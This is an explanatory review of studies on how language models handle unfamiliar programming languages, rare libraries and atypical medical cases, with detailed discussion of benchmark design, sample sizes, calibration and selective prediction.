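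It is less clear which models produced the scores. The later version of the paper lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, while an earlier one lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, but all 75 scores for these models are the same in both versions. Many are zeros, but three new models are unlikely to match their predecessors on every nonzero score, so the scores probably belong to the older models. The versions also differ on whether the models could see the test cases.

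### Agents that could run their programs

In June 2026, the same group published much higher scores in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). They gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The agents could run their code any number of times and reuse files from earlier problems. They could submit up to three answers per problem, and after each one they learned only how many of six hidden tests it had passed.

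The last column gives each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from popular Python projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% | 79% |
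| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% | 32.5% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 11.3% | 77% |

Agents that are about equally good at ordinary programming can have very different accuracy gaps. Kimi K2.5 scored within 3 points of Opus 4.6 on the Python projects but solved only about an eighth as many esoteric problems. The agents ran in different software, which might have favoured some of them. But when the researchers moved GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to the software Kimi used, both did about as well as before on Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

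The Whitespace results cast doubt on the idea that models had failed because they did not know the language. In the earlier tests, models told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks still added visible text, and none solved any problems. As agents, three models solved all 80, and even the small Haiku 4.5 solved 81%. The models may have needed a way to check and correct their output more than extra training on Whitespace.

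Being able to run programs was not enough by itself, though. Sharma and Chopra had earlier tested two agents with that ability, Codex and a Claude agent using Opus 4.5, which solved 11 and 10 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. Opus 4.6 solved 64. Opus 4.6 was newer and also had more freedom to experiment, and the two studies don't show how much each difference mattered.

GPT-5.4 failed only one of the test's 320 problems, so the test can't show whether later models are better. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long tasks with feedback, and found that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings had doubled about every three months. Its tasks were not about rare languages, but newer agents probably adapt to those faster too.

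### Competence or a way around the language?

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by hand. They wrote a generator, a Python program whose output is a program in the other language. For example, this line of Python produces the part of the Brainfuck program above that subtracts 48:

```
print("+" * 6 + "[->" + "-" * 8 + "<]")
```

A longer generator can name each cell and keep track of which one the program is using. It can also define once how to split a number into digits, and reuse those steps in every program that needs them. When Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. The instructions had not suggested this method.

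Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The ban made little difference on Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents had mostly written the programs directly. The method also works with languages other than Python. The two agents solved 63 and 77 of the Brainfuck problems with generators written in JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with generators written in Rust.

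So most of the success on Brainfuck came from skill in familiar languages. But an agent can't write a working generator without understanding what each Brainfuck command does. Human programmers also work this way. Nearly all of them write in a convenient language and let another program, a compiler, translate it into the basic instructions that a processor runs.

The ban also made the task far more laborious. Even a person who knew the rules perfectly would make mistakes typing thousands of Brainfuck characters by hand, so the drop in scores doesn't reflect unfamiliarity alone. The scores under the ban are still a large improvement on the earlier tests, in which no model solved any problem above the easiest level. Only 20 of the problems are at that level, so Opus 4.6 must have solved at least 7 harder ones by hand and GPT-5.4 at least 9.

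The strongest agents therefore seem to know the rules of Brainfuck without being fluent in it. The difference matters little to someone who only wants a working program, but it matters for the accuracy gap because these agents still solve only about a third of the problems when they have to write in the language directly.

Weaker agents needed more than the idea. The researchers gave three of them written advice on using generators, and then also a small library of working Python code for building them. The library contained no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

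| Agent | Alone | With written advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6. It could already identify the tools as useful but had struggled to build them. Haiku 4.5 could not use the tools even when they were ready-made.

### Rare languages that are not strange

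Brainfuck is both rare and strange, so it's unclear which property causes models' low scores in it. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested models on two languages that are rare but fairly conventional. Gleam is a language for programs that do many things at once, and its first stable version appeared in March 2024. MoonBit is a general-purpose language, mainly for cloud computing, whose compiler became available in December 2024.

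They translated 227 hard tasks into these two languages and seven better-known ones. Gleam's creator checked 50 of the translated tasks and found no major problems. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3 then attempted each task once, without documentation or tools. All four models were old by the time the results came out in June 2026.

| Languages | Public GitHub repositories (July 2025) | Hard tasks solved |
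|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 21.5 million, 18.7 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | From 981,000 (R) to 22,200 (Racket) | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 2,900, 400 | 0–1% |

Each range covers every combination of model and language in its row. The first two ranges overlap considerably, so a model can do almost as well in a fairly uncommon language as in Python. Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, but each model still solved at least 27% of the hard tasks in it. Gleam has about an eighth as many repositories as Racket, and no model solved more than 1%.

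So models can fail even in a language that isn't strange. The drop may be so sudden because one invalid line usually stops a whole program from running. A model that gets Gleam's grammar right most of the time could still score close to zero.

These results apply more to languages that are absent from the training data than to ones that are rare in it. OpenAI finished collecting the training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini in October 2023, before Gleam or MoonBit had a stable release. Before March 2024, GitHub had only 560 repositories for Gleam and 7 for MoonBit. Later models will have had more Gleam code to learn from, so the 0–1% figure may not apply to them.

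Giagnorio and colleagues also tried to teach the models the two languages using solved examples, relevant pages of documentation, and further training on the small amount of code available. More pretraining helped most, raising accuracy on the hard tasks to about 15%.

But pretraining can damage a finished model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore trained the base version on the new language, then added the difference in weights between the ordinary finished model and its original base version. This restored the ability to follow instructions without repeating the expensive training behind it, and raised accuracy to more than 25%. That is still below the worst result in Racket or any of the other less common languages.

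### Tasks mistaken for familiar ones

Models can also fail in Python, the language they know best, when a task resembles a more familiar one. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 tasks from four popular benchmarks. All six failed the same 114 tasks, and the researchers read the answers to find out why.

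The most common problem, found in 67 of the tasks, was that models took a sound approach but got a step wrong or left one out. In 45 tasks, they mistook the task for a different type of problem. Wrongly formatted output contributed to failures in 42 tasks, and unusual inputs, such as folders inside other folders, in 29. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

One task gives the program a string of square brackets and asks whether deleting some of them could leave one complete pair inside another. It resembles the well-known exercise of checking that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. All six models wrote programs that used the standard method for that exercise and returned "yes" as soon as a pair closed inside another open bracket. The programs did not check that the outer bracket was ever closed, so they would wrongly return "yes" for "[[]". This is an example of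 the Einstellung effect, and it occurred on a short problem in a common language.

Ordinary difficulty does not explain most of the failures. Longer and more complicated solutions were associated with more failures on only one of the four benchmarks, LiveCodeBench. But some of the 114 tasks were unfair because their instructions were vague and their tests were strict. A program could fail for using a reasonable column name that the test did not expect.

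Good programming habits can also hurt models on such tests. In a task that involved going through a range of network addresses, Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it skipped two addresses that programmers conventionally leave out. The generally weaker Llama 3.3 70B followed the instructions literally and passed. Sharifloo and colleagues did not rate how typical the tasks were or give them to human programmers, so their study shows that models make this kind of mistake but not how much it lowers their accuracy.

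### Unfamiliar libraries and changed interfaces

Most professional programmers meet unfamiliar libraries (collections of ready-made code) far more often than unfamiliar languages, but there is less evidence on how models handle rare libraries. Of the 114 tasks that every model failed, 76 came from BigCodeBench-Hard, which tests the use of external libraries. However, Sharifloo and colleagues did not compare common libraries with rare ones, and vague instructions were also most common in that benchmark.

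Sharma and colleagues cite two evaluations from 2025, Convex Evals and Fullstack-Bench, in which models broke rules specific to a particular software platform. In their own experiment, which they designed for another purpose, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini used the generator library very effectively, even though it was too new for any model to have learned it in training. The library was small and written in Python, and it came with notes, which many internal company libraries lack. Haiku 4.5 had the same notes but hardly benefited.

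A familiar interface can also change after a model's training ends. MoonBit gained a new way of organising code in May 2025, and Giagnorio and colleagues trained their models only on MoonBit files created that year so that they would learn the current form of the language. A model may have been trained on thousands of examples of a library's old version and only a few of the new one. More exposure to the library could then make the model more likely to write code that no longer works. Researchers could test this by setting the same task for both versions, providing the documentation for each, and counting how often the model's code for the new version follows the old rules.

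## How should a benchmark sample unusual cases?

A benchmark should test typical and atypical cases of the same diseases as two separate groups, with enough cases in each to measure the difference. Few existing benchmarks do this. Some mix a handful of unusual cases into a large test, where they hardly affect the score. Others contain only unusual cases, so there are no typical cases to compare them with.

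### What an average hides

Suppose 95% of a test's cases are canonical and 5% are atypical. A model gets 95% of the canonical cases right and 40% of the atypical ones. Its overall score is:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%

A second model that was equally good on canonical cases but got 80% of the atypical ones right would score 94.25%. It solves twice as many atypical cases as the first model, but its score is only 2 points higher.

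Among 1,000 such patients, the first model gets about 48 of the 950 canonical cases and 30 of the 50 atypical cases wrong. The atypical patients are 5% of the total but account for 39% of the mistakes.

Averages hide similar differences in real tests. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The overall score was 54%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. That analysis was possible because every problem in MATH has a topic label. To do the same for atypical patients, researchers first need to label how typical each case is.

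### Where unusual cases come from

There are five main ways to find or make unusual cases, and each produces a biased sample.

| Source of cases | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Published case reports | Real patients with a known diagnosis | Doctors publish surprising cases that they eventually solved, and models may have read them |
| Expert ratings of typicality | Measure typicality directly | Results depend on the definition, and raters usually know the diagnosis |
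| Counts in hospital records or training text | Cover many cases cheaply | They find rare diseases more easily than rare presentations |
| Edited copies of familiar cases | Nearly everything else stays the same | Researchers choose the change, which may seldom occur in real patients |
| Computer-generated cases | Researchers control every feature | Only presentations that the generator's rules allow can appear |

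Case reports leave out patients whom nobody managed to diagnose. Buckley and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using referral letters for 72 patients who had not yet been diagnosed. When the researchers scored the answers, 46 of these patients still had only a suspected diagnosis. Including such patients makes the sample more realistic but the answer key less reliable.

Journals' selection of cases can also hide the effect of rarity. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built from 1,407 case reports published in the first half of 2025, each labelled by clinicians as rare or common. For most models, accuracy on the two groups differed by less than 5 percentage points, and GPT-5 and o3 did better on the rare cases. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models do worse on rare diseases. One possible explanation is that journals will publish an ordinary case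 of a rare disease but usually accept a common disease only when it presents strangely, which would make the "common" cases unusually hard.

Published cases also carry a risk of contamination, because a model may have seen them in training. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older case reports but nearly 10 points lower on reports that appeared after its training data ended. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test based on online medical discussions, showed a similar fall on newer cases across 38 models, though Buckley and colleagues found no such fall on journal puzzles. Contamination may not fully explain the falls, because medical knowledge also changes and newer cases may be harder. Wang and colleagues plan to replace all their cases every six months, at an estimated cost of $53,500 each time.

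When experts rate how typical cases are, the number counted as atypical depends on the cut-off. In the Japanese study of 930 outpatients, more than three times as many patients counted as atypical under the lenient cut-off as under the strict one. Raters who know the diagnosis may also find the presentation more typical than it would have seemed at the time.

Sampling from hospital records avoids journals' selection of cases, but the records contain only what doctors recognised. If a doctor mistook a heart attack for gastritis and nobody corrected the mistake, the recorded diagnosis is gastritis. Records also include few patients with any one rare disease. The 192 diagnoses that Eiz AlDin and colleagues confirmed covered 120 diseases, leaving too few patients per disease to compare typical and atypical presentations. Outside researchers can rarely count cases in the training text as an alternative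 to using records.

Matched sets of real cases are a compromise between ordinary samples and edited cases, such as the counterfactual pairs in MedEinst. Mayer and colleagues used images of 20 parts of the body and checked that image quality was comparable in the typical and atypical groups. For written cases, researchers could match the groups on disease, length and the number of findings.

### CUPCase

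*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) is a test of "clinically uncommon patient cases" built from reports published in the *Journal of Medical Case Reports* between 2012 and 2020. The cases include rare diseases, uncommon presentations of common diseases, and unexpected responses to treatment. The full paper gives the number of cases as 3,562, and the online abstract gives it as 3,563.

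The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to extract each patient's final diagnosis and delete it from the text, along with any later treatment. When they checked 35 cases, 5 still contained the diagnosis. They ran a second round of deletions and found no problems in another 35. This is reassuring, but with only 35 cases checked, the diagnosis could still remain in as many as 8% of the full set.

They then made a multiple-choice version. Software compared the name of each diagnosis with 94,766 entries in a standard catalogue of diagnoses and ranked the entries by similarity of meaning. The researchers assumed that the closest entry was the correct diagnosis under another name and used the next three as wrong options.

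This method finds similar names, which may belong to very different diseases. In one question, the correct answer is Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that often causes skin cancers, and one wrong option is "Goniosynechiae, right eye", a kind of scarring inside the eye. A doctor would be unlikely to confuse the two. The wrong options also use the catalogue's wording, while the correct one comes from the case report, so a model might sometimes identify the right answer by its style.

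Perets and colleagues tested 13 models in both formats. These are some of the results:

| Model | Multiple choice (accuracy) | Free text (similarity score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.7% | 72.7 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 85.6% | 59.8 |
| MedLM-Large (medical) | 84.4% | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 50.7 |
| Meerkat (medical) | 77.5% | 51.1 |

The second column of scores uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not the percentage of correct answers. Perets and colleagues also scored the wrong options in the multiple-choice test this way, and those options averaged between 68.0 and 69.5. GPT-4o's free-text answers were therefore only about 7 or 8 points closer to the correct diagnosis than the wrong options were. The comparison is demanding because the researchers had picked those options for their similarity to the correct diagnosis,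 but it shows that a score of 76 need not mean that most answers were right.

GPT-4o also did surprisingly well with only the first fifth of each case, scoring 76.8% on multiple choice and 67.7 on free text. The researchers see this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis. Alternatively, the options may have given away many of the multiple-choice answers, since the free-text score with so little of the case was no higher than the score for the wrong options. Testing a model on the options without the case description would help show which explanation is right.

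Later work shows how much the scoring rule matters. Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, gave 500 of the cases to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and asked for five possible diagnoses without offering any options. The list included the exact name of the correct diagnosis for 6.6% of patients. Counting names that shared enough words with it raised the figure to 34.4%, and counting names with a similar meaning raised it to 75.2%. A doctor would have to grade the answers to find the true figure, because exact matching rejects correct synonyms and matching by meaning can accept a related but different disease.

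Some answers in the key are also doubtful. Perets and colleagues asked specialists to examine two of GPT-4o's errors. In one, the model diagnosed a Thai woman with balantidiasis, a parasitic infection, but the expected answer was suspected lupus with kidney disease. Laboratory staff had found the parasite in her urine three times, and the title of the original case report names both conditions, so GPT-4o had given one of two correct diagnoses. The specialist who examined the other error thought the case would be difficult even for an experienced physician.

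CUPCase has no typical cases for comparison, and the researchers did not test doctors on it. GPT-4o's score of 87.9% therefore doesn't show whether the unusual features of these cases made them harder. The reports were online before GPT-4o's training, and Perets and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may include them.

### MTDiag

A benchmark can supply the missing typical cases by combining several sources. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *MTDiag*, released in August 2026, put three together:

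| Source | Type of case | Number |
|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Computer-generated patients with 49 diseases | 1.3 million |
| MIMIC-IV | Real visits to an American emergency department | 68,346 |
| *American Journal of Case Reports* | Rare, atypical or difficult cases | 415 |

The test is a conversation. The model sees only the patient's main complaint, such as a headache that has lasted three weeks, and must ask questions before it makes a diagnosis. A second model plays the patient, choosing its replies from prewritten sentences so that it can't invent symptoms.

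Chouayfati and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each source. This is essential because the case reports make up only 0.03% of the collection, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose just 0.03 percentage points from its overall score.

Separate scores would still not measure the effect of typicality, since the sources also differ in their diseases and in how much they record about each patient. Even the emergency patients may not have canonical presentations. The researchers excluded people who arrived by ambulance or rated their pain above 8 out of 10, because they would be unlikely to consult a chatbot. Those rules would exclude many heart attack patients with crushing chest pain but keep those who walked in with nausea and fatigue.

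One of the proposed measures may also work better for canonical patients than for atypical ones. It gives the most credit for asking about the disease's most common symptoms, but the question that decides an atypical patient's diagnosis may be about a rare symptom. Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet used the collection to compare models, so it is unclear how much these problems matter.

### Separating incomplete cases from ambiguous ones

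*MENTALBENCH* (2026) is a set of 24,750 psychiatric cases with four types of difficulty. The researchers worked with a psychiatrist to turn the official American criteria for 23 disorders into a network of rules, then used three language models to write cases that fit them.

The first type of case is a complete, orderly summary in the style of a medical chart. In the second, the patient describes similar problems in everyday words and leaves things out. The third and fourth types involve two disorders with overlapping symptoms. For example, schizoaffective disorder and severe depression can both involve hallucinations and low mood, and telling them apart depends partly on whether the psychotic symptoms last at least two weeks on their own. The third type omits the detail that would separate the two disorders, so the correct answer is to name both, while the fourth includes it, so only one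 is correct.

| Model | Complete chart | Patient's account | Two diagnoses fit | One diagnosis fits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 88% | 9% | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 80% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% | 47% |

The last two types, cases in which one disorder fits and cases in which two fit, are useful mainly as a pair. A test with only one type would have rewarded models that tend to name that number of disorders, whether or not they could tell the cases apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 models lean towards naming one, while Qwen3-235B leans towards two.

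Part of the difficulty came from the instructions, which let models choose one or more answers for these cases. When the researchers told the models to choose exactly one, they did well on the cases with a single correct diagnosis. So the models could often identify the disorder that fitted best but misjudged whether the evidence ruled out the other. As with triage, the answer format can change the conclusions people draw from a test.

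The comparison between charts and patients' accounts is harder to interpret, because it changes the writing style as well as the amount of information. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters lost an average of 10.6 points on the patients' accounts and larger ones lost only 3.7, but either change could have caused these losses. GPT-5 mini did better on the patients' accounts than on the charts, which missing information can't explain.

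Generated cases also can't be more unusual than the rules used to generate them allow. A real patient may have a symptom that the official criteria don't mention, or describe a symptom in a way that no language model would write. Two experts rated a sample of 220 cases as highly realistic, but a set of realistic cases can still leave out the most unusual patients.

### Finding what a benchmark has missed

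Researchers who build a benchmark may overlook whole topics. Bohacek and colleagues developed a method for finding these omissions using a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active for one concept, such as cooking times or computer security. Another model then writes a short label for each feature.

The method first measures how strongly each question in a benchmark activates each concept. Concepts with almost no activity are gaps in the benchmark. It then estimates the model's performance on each concept:

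performance on a concept = sum of (score × activation) ÷ sum of activations

Suppose three questions activate the concept "chest pain" at strengths of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the model gets only the second one right. The model's score for the concept is 0.2 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0), or 20%. The third question doesn't count because it has nothing to do with chest pain.

The researchers applied the method to ten popular benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B. The best-covered concepts included discussions of English football. All ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, including one labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Explaining this is useful when a patient's symptoms fit no obvious disease. One exam-based benchmark did not cover a concept about the thorough and objective assessment of evidence.

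Bohacek and colleagues point out that a low score on a concept may only mean that it appears in hard questions. The method also can't detect concepts that the model doesn't represent, which is a serious limitation for the rarest material. And because it examines concepts one at a time, it is better suited to finding neglected topics than neglected presentations. For example, it could show that a benchmark covers both heart attacks and sore throats thoroughly, even if no question describes a heart attack that causes a sore throat.

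### How much does rewording matter?

If a benchmark takes its typical cases from textbooks and its atypical ones from patients' messages, differences in wording alone could produce a gap in scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such an effect might be by testing eight models on questions from popular benchmarks and on altered versions with the same correct answers.

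The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging change of its kind, so it overstates the effect of a typical change.

| Model | Paraphrasing | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra characters around the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
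| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Paraphrasing alone made little difference to any model except GPT-5. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model may make a question easier by tidying it up. Typos and spacing errors, which are common in real messages, lowered every model's score by several points.

The average score can also stay the same when many individual answers change. For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variation in correctness came from answering the same question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. For the commercial models, the share was over a quarter. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some answers would have switched even without a change in form. A single change also altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of comparisons.

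An accuracy gap of 5 points between differently written groups of cases is weak evidence about typicality because the wording could account for it, but a gap of 40 points is too large for ordinary rewording to explain. Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by writing both groups in the same style and giving the model several versions of each case.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on typical cases and 70% on atypical ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. The number of cases they need in each group is approximately:

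(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle part reflects how much results vary within each group, and the last part is the square of the gap. Small gaps therefore require far more cases. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 cases per group, while detecting a fall from 80% to 40% takes only about 20.

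By this standard, the 25 cases that Shikino and colleagues gave to GPT-4 were enough to detect only a very large effect. Finding 290 atypical patients can also be slow. If 6.7% of patients are atypical, as they were under the strict cut-off in the Japanese study, researchers would have to review about 4,300 records.

Using counterfactual pairs reduces the number of cases required. Suppose a model solves only the typical version in 15% of pairs and only the atypical version in 5%, which gives the same 10-point gap. About 155 pairs would be enough, or 310 cases instead of 580. But repeated versions of one case, such as the 16 variants of each ChatGPT Health vignette, don't count as new cases.

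### Reporting the results

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy separately for each group, or stratum, with the number of cases in each. Some researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the score on the group where the model does worst. In the example at the start of this section, worst-group accuracy is 40% for the first model and 80% for the second, a difference that barely shows in the overall scores.

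The way scores are summarised can change which model looks best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on *MENTALBENCH*, but its worst-group accuracy was only 15%. GPT-4o, a much older model, had the best worst-group accuracy, at 40%. Only one diagnosis fits in more than half of the cases, so the overall score favours models that tend to give a single answer. GPT-5 mini beat Qwen3-235B by almost 14 points overall, but Qwen3-235B would lead by about 1.5 points if the four types of case counted equally.

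Worst-group accuracy can be misleading when the groups are small. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of ten groups of 20 cases, its lowest group score would still average about 66% by chance. LiveClin has up to 20 cases in each of 72 disease groups, so its lowest group scores could be misleading too.

Benchmarks should also report how doctors do on the same questions. Wang and colleagues tested physicians on 100 randomly chosen LiveClin cases. The more senior group did better than every model, but GPT-5 and o3 slightly outscored the less senior group. Comparing how much accuracy drops from typical to atypical cases for models and for doctors would take more cases. Showing that a model's drop is 10 points larger than the doctors' takes roughly twice as many cases per group as showing that a 10-point drop exists.

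A test with equal numbers of typical and atypical cases is efficient for measuring the gap, but its average doesn't predict performance in a clinic. The first model in the example would score 67.5% on such a test. Weighting the two groups by how common they are among patients brings the score back to 92.25%. The weighted score also depends on the definition of "atypical". With the same accuracy in each group, it would be 91% under the Japanese study's strict cut-off and 83% under its lenient one, which counted 21.7% of patients as atypical.

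Weighting by prevalence treats every error as equally serious. Researchers can instead weight errors by the harm they cause. *MTDiag* has three categories of harm: recommending a dangerous treatment, delaying urgent care, and leaving out essential advice. If each missed atypical case in the example did ten times as much harm as a missed canonical one, the 5% of patients with atypical presentations would account for 86% of the total harm. People will disagree about the right weights, so researchers should also publish the unweighted results for each group so that hospitals can apply their own weights.

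## Can a model tell that a case is atypical, and what helps it?

A model can rate how unusual a case looks, but in medicine those ratings have been a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. Of the remedies researchers have tried, having the model look up medical literature and similar patients has produced the largest gains on rare diseases. The gains seem much smaller for patients whom doctors had already failed to diagnose.

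### Scoring how unusual a case is

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, defined a score for how atypical a case is. The calculation takes the probability of the case's features within each category, keeps the highest one, and converts it to a logarithm:

atypicality = −ln (highest probability of these features in any category)

For example, suppose that throat discomfort is the only symptom in 1% of the heart attack patients and 1% of the gastritis patients at the invented clinic from earlier.

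| Symptoms | Share of heart attacks | Share of gastritis cases | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 60% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Nausea and fatigue alone | 10% | 40% | 0.9 |
| Throat discomfort alone | 1% | 1% | 4.6 |

The score flags the throat patient, who resembles neither group. But it rates a heart attack patient with only nausea and fatigue as almost as typical as one with chest pain, because those symptoms are common in gastritis. That patient would score 2.3 if measured against heart attacks alone, but that calculation requires already knowing the diagnosis. A score of this kind can therefore detect a patient who is unlike anyone in the training data, but it will miss one who looks like a typical patient with a different disease.

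Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, text classifiers and Alpaca 7B, a small language model that sorted news articles, film reviews and questions into categories. For Alpaca, they measured atypicality by how improbable the input text was. In all three settings, accuracy fell and overconfidence rose as inputs became more atypical. The models also made more errors on atypical inputs than on typical ones with the same confidence, so the atypicality score adds information beyond confidence.

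They then used the score to correct the models' probabilities. The correction is larger for more atypical inputs, and its settings are learned from labelled examples. On photographs of skin conditions, the corrected classifier was 69% accurate on the skin-tone group where it did worst. Two other correction methods reached only 63% on their best group, although one of them used skin-tone labels and the new method did not.

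These results are only weak evidence about diagnosis by language models. Sorting news into sport and business is much easier than diagnosis, and an article on an ordinary subject can be improbable text just because it is oddly worded.

### Asking the model for a rating

Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities that such a score needs. Qin and colleagues instead asked the model for an answer, a confidence level and one or more typicality ratings between 0 (highly atypical) and 1 (typical). They then adjusted the confidence:

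adjusted confidence = stated confidence × average of e^(rating − 1)

Suppose a model is 90% confident and rates three symptoms 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The three terms are 1, 0.61 and 0.45, which average 0.69, so the adjusted confidence is about 62%. The formula never raises confidence, and even if every rating is 0, it leaves 37% of the original figure.

The researchers tried two versions, one that rated each symptom and one that gave a single rating to the whole scenario. They tested four models from 2024 or earlier on three sets of medical questions. The table shows the MedQA results for the whole-scenario version. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

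| Model | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain question | 53% | 35 points | 0.55 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 54% | 32 points | 0.61 |
| | Scenario rating | 51% | 8 points | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain question | 76% | 13 points | 0.67 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 83% | 7 points | 0.71 |
| | Scenario rating | 74% | 9 points | 0.69 |

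The scenario rating greatly reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error, but probably not by identifying the cases the model got wrong. GPT-3.5 was overconfident almost everywhere, so multiplying every confidence by 0.6 could have had a similar effect. In 9 of 12 comparisons across all models and question sets, the scenario rating made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Rating each symptom made confidence a better guide in 8 of 12, but generally reduced calibration error less.

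Qin and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between GPT-3.5's typicality ratings and either its accuracy or its calibration error. This may be partly because some of the exam questions do not ask for a diagnosis. On MedQA, step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4 Turbo better calibration and higher accuracy than the typicality ratings did, so the method probably would not add much to a current reasoning model.

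### When should a model leave a case to someone else?

A model that recognised its doubtful cases could answer only the others. In this approach, called selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence passes a threshold and sends the remaining cases to someone else. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, released in August 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed how low accuracy on rare diseases limits what any threshold can achieve:

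highest possible accuracy on answered cases = p ÷ c (or 100%, if that is lower)

Here p is the share of all cases the model gets right, and c is the share it answers. The best of the eight small models in their study was right on 4.6% of patients with the rarest diseases, those affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. It would diagnose 46 out of 1,000 such patients correctly (p = 0.046). If it answers only for the 100 patients it is most confident about (c = 0.1), and these include all 46, its accuracy is still 46%. Better calibration can't raise that figure, because the model diagnosed none of the other patients correctly.

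The small models did much worse than this limit. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's most confident group covered 16% of patients, and its diagnoses were right for only 16% of that group. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was so uniform that the smallest group it could single out contained 92% of patients.

Stated confidence was also misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's calibration error rose from 42 points on less rare diseases to 73 on the rarest. Yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, scoring 0.90 on the scale used above. So a model's confidence can help identify its errors even when the model makes too many to be usable.

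This limit does not apply to stronger models. DeepSeek-V4 has 16–22% accuracy on the rarest diseases, so a perfect confidence threshold could select a tenth of the cases with 100% accuracy. In practice, the DeepSeek models had more than 50% accuracy on the tenth of cases they were most confident about.

### Matching findings instead of asking a language model

Jiang and colleagues compared the language models with a much simpler retrieval system that matches a patient's findings against the profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. The table shows how often each system ranked the right disease first.

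| System | Less rare diseases | Rarest diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
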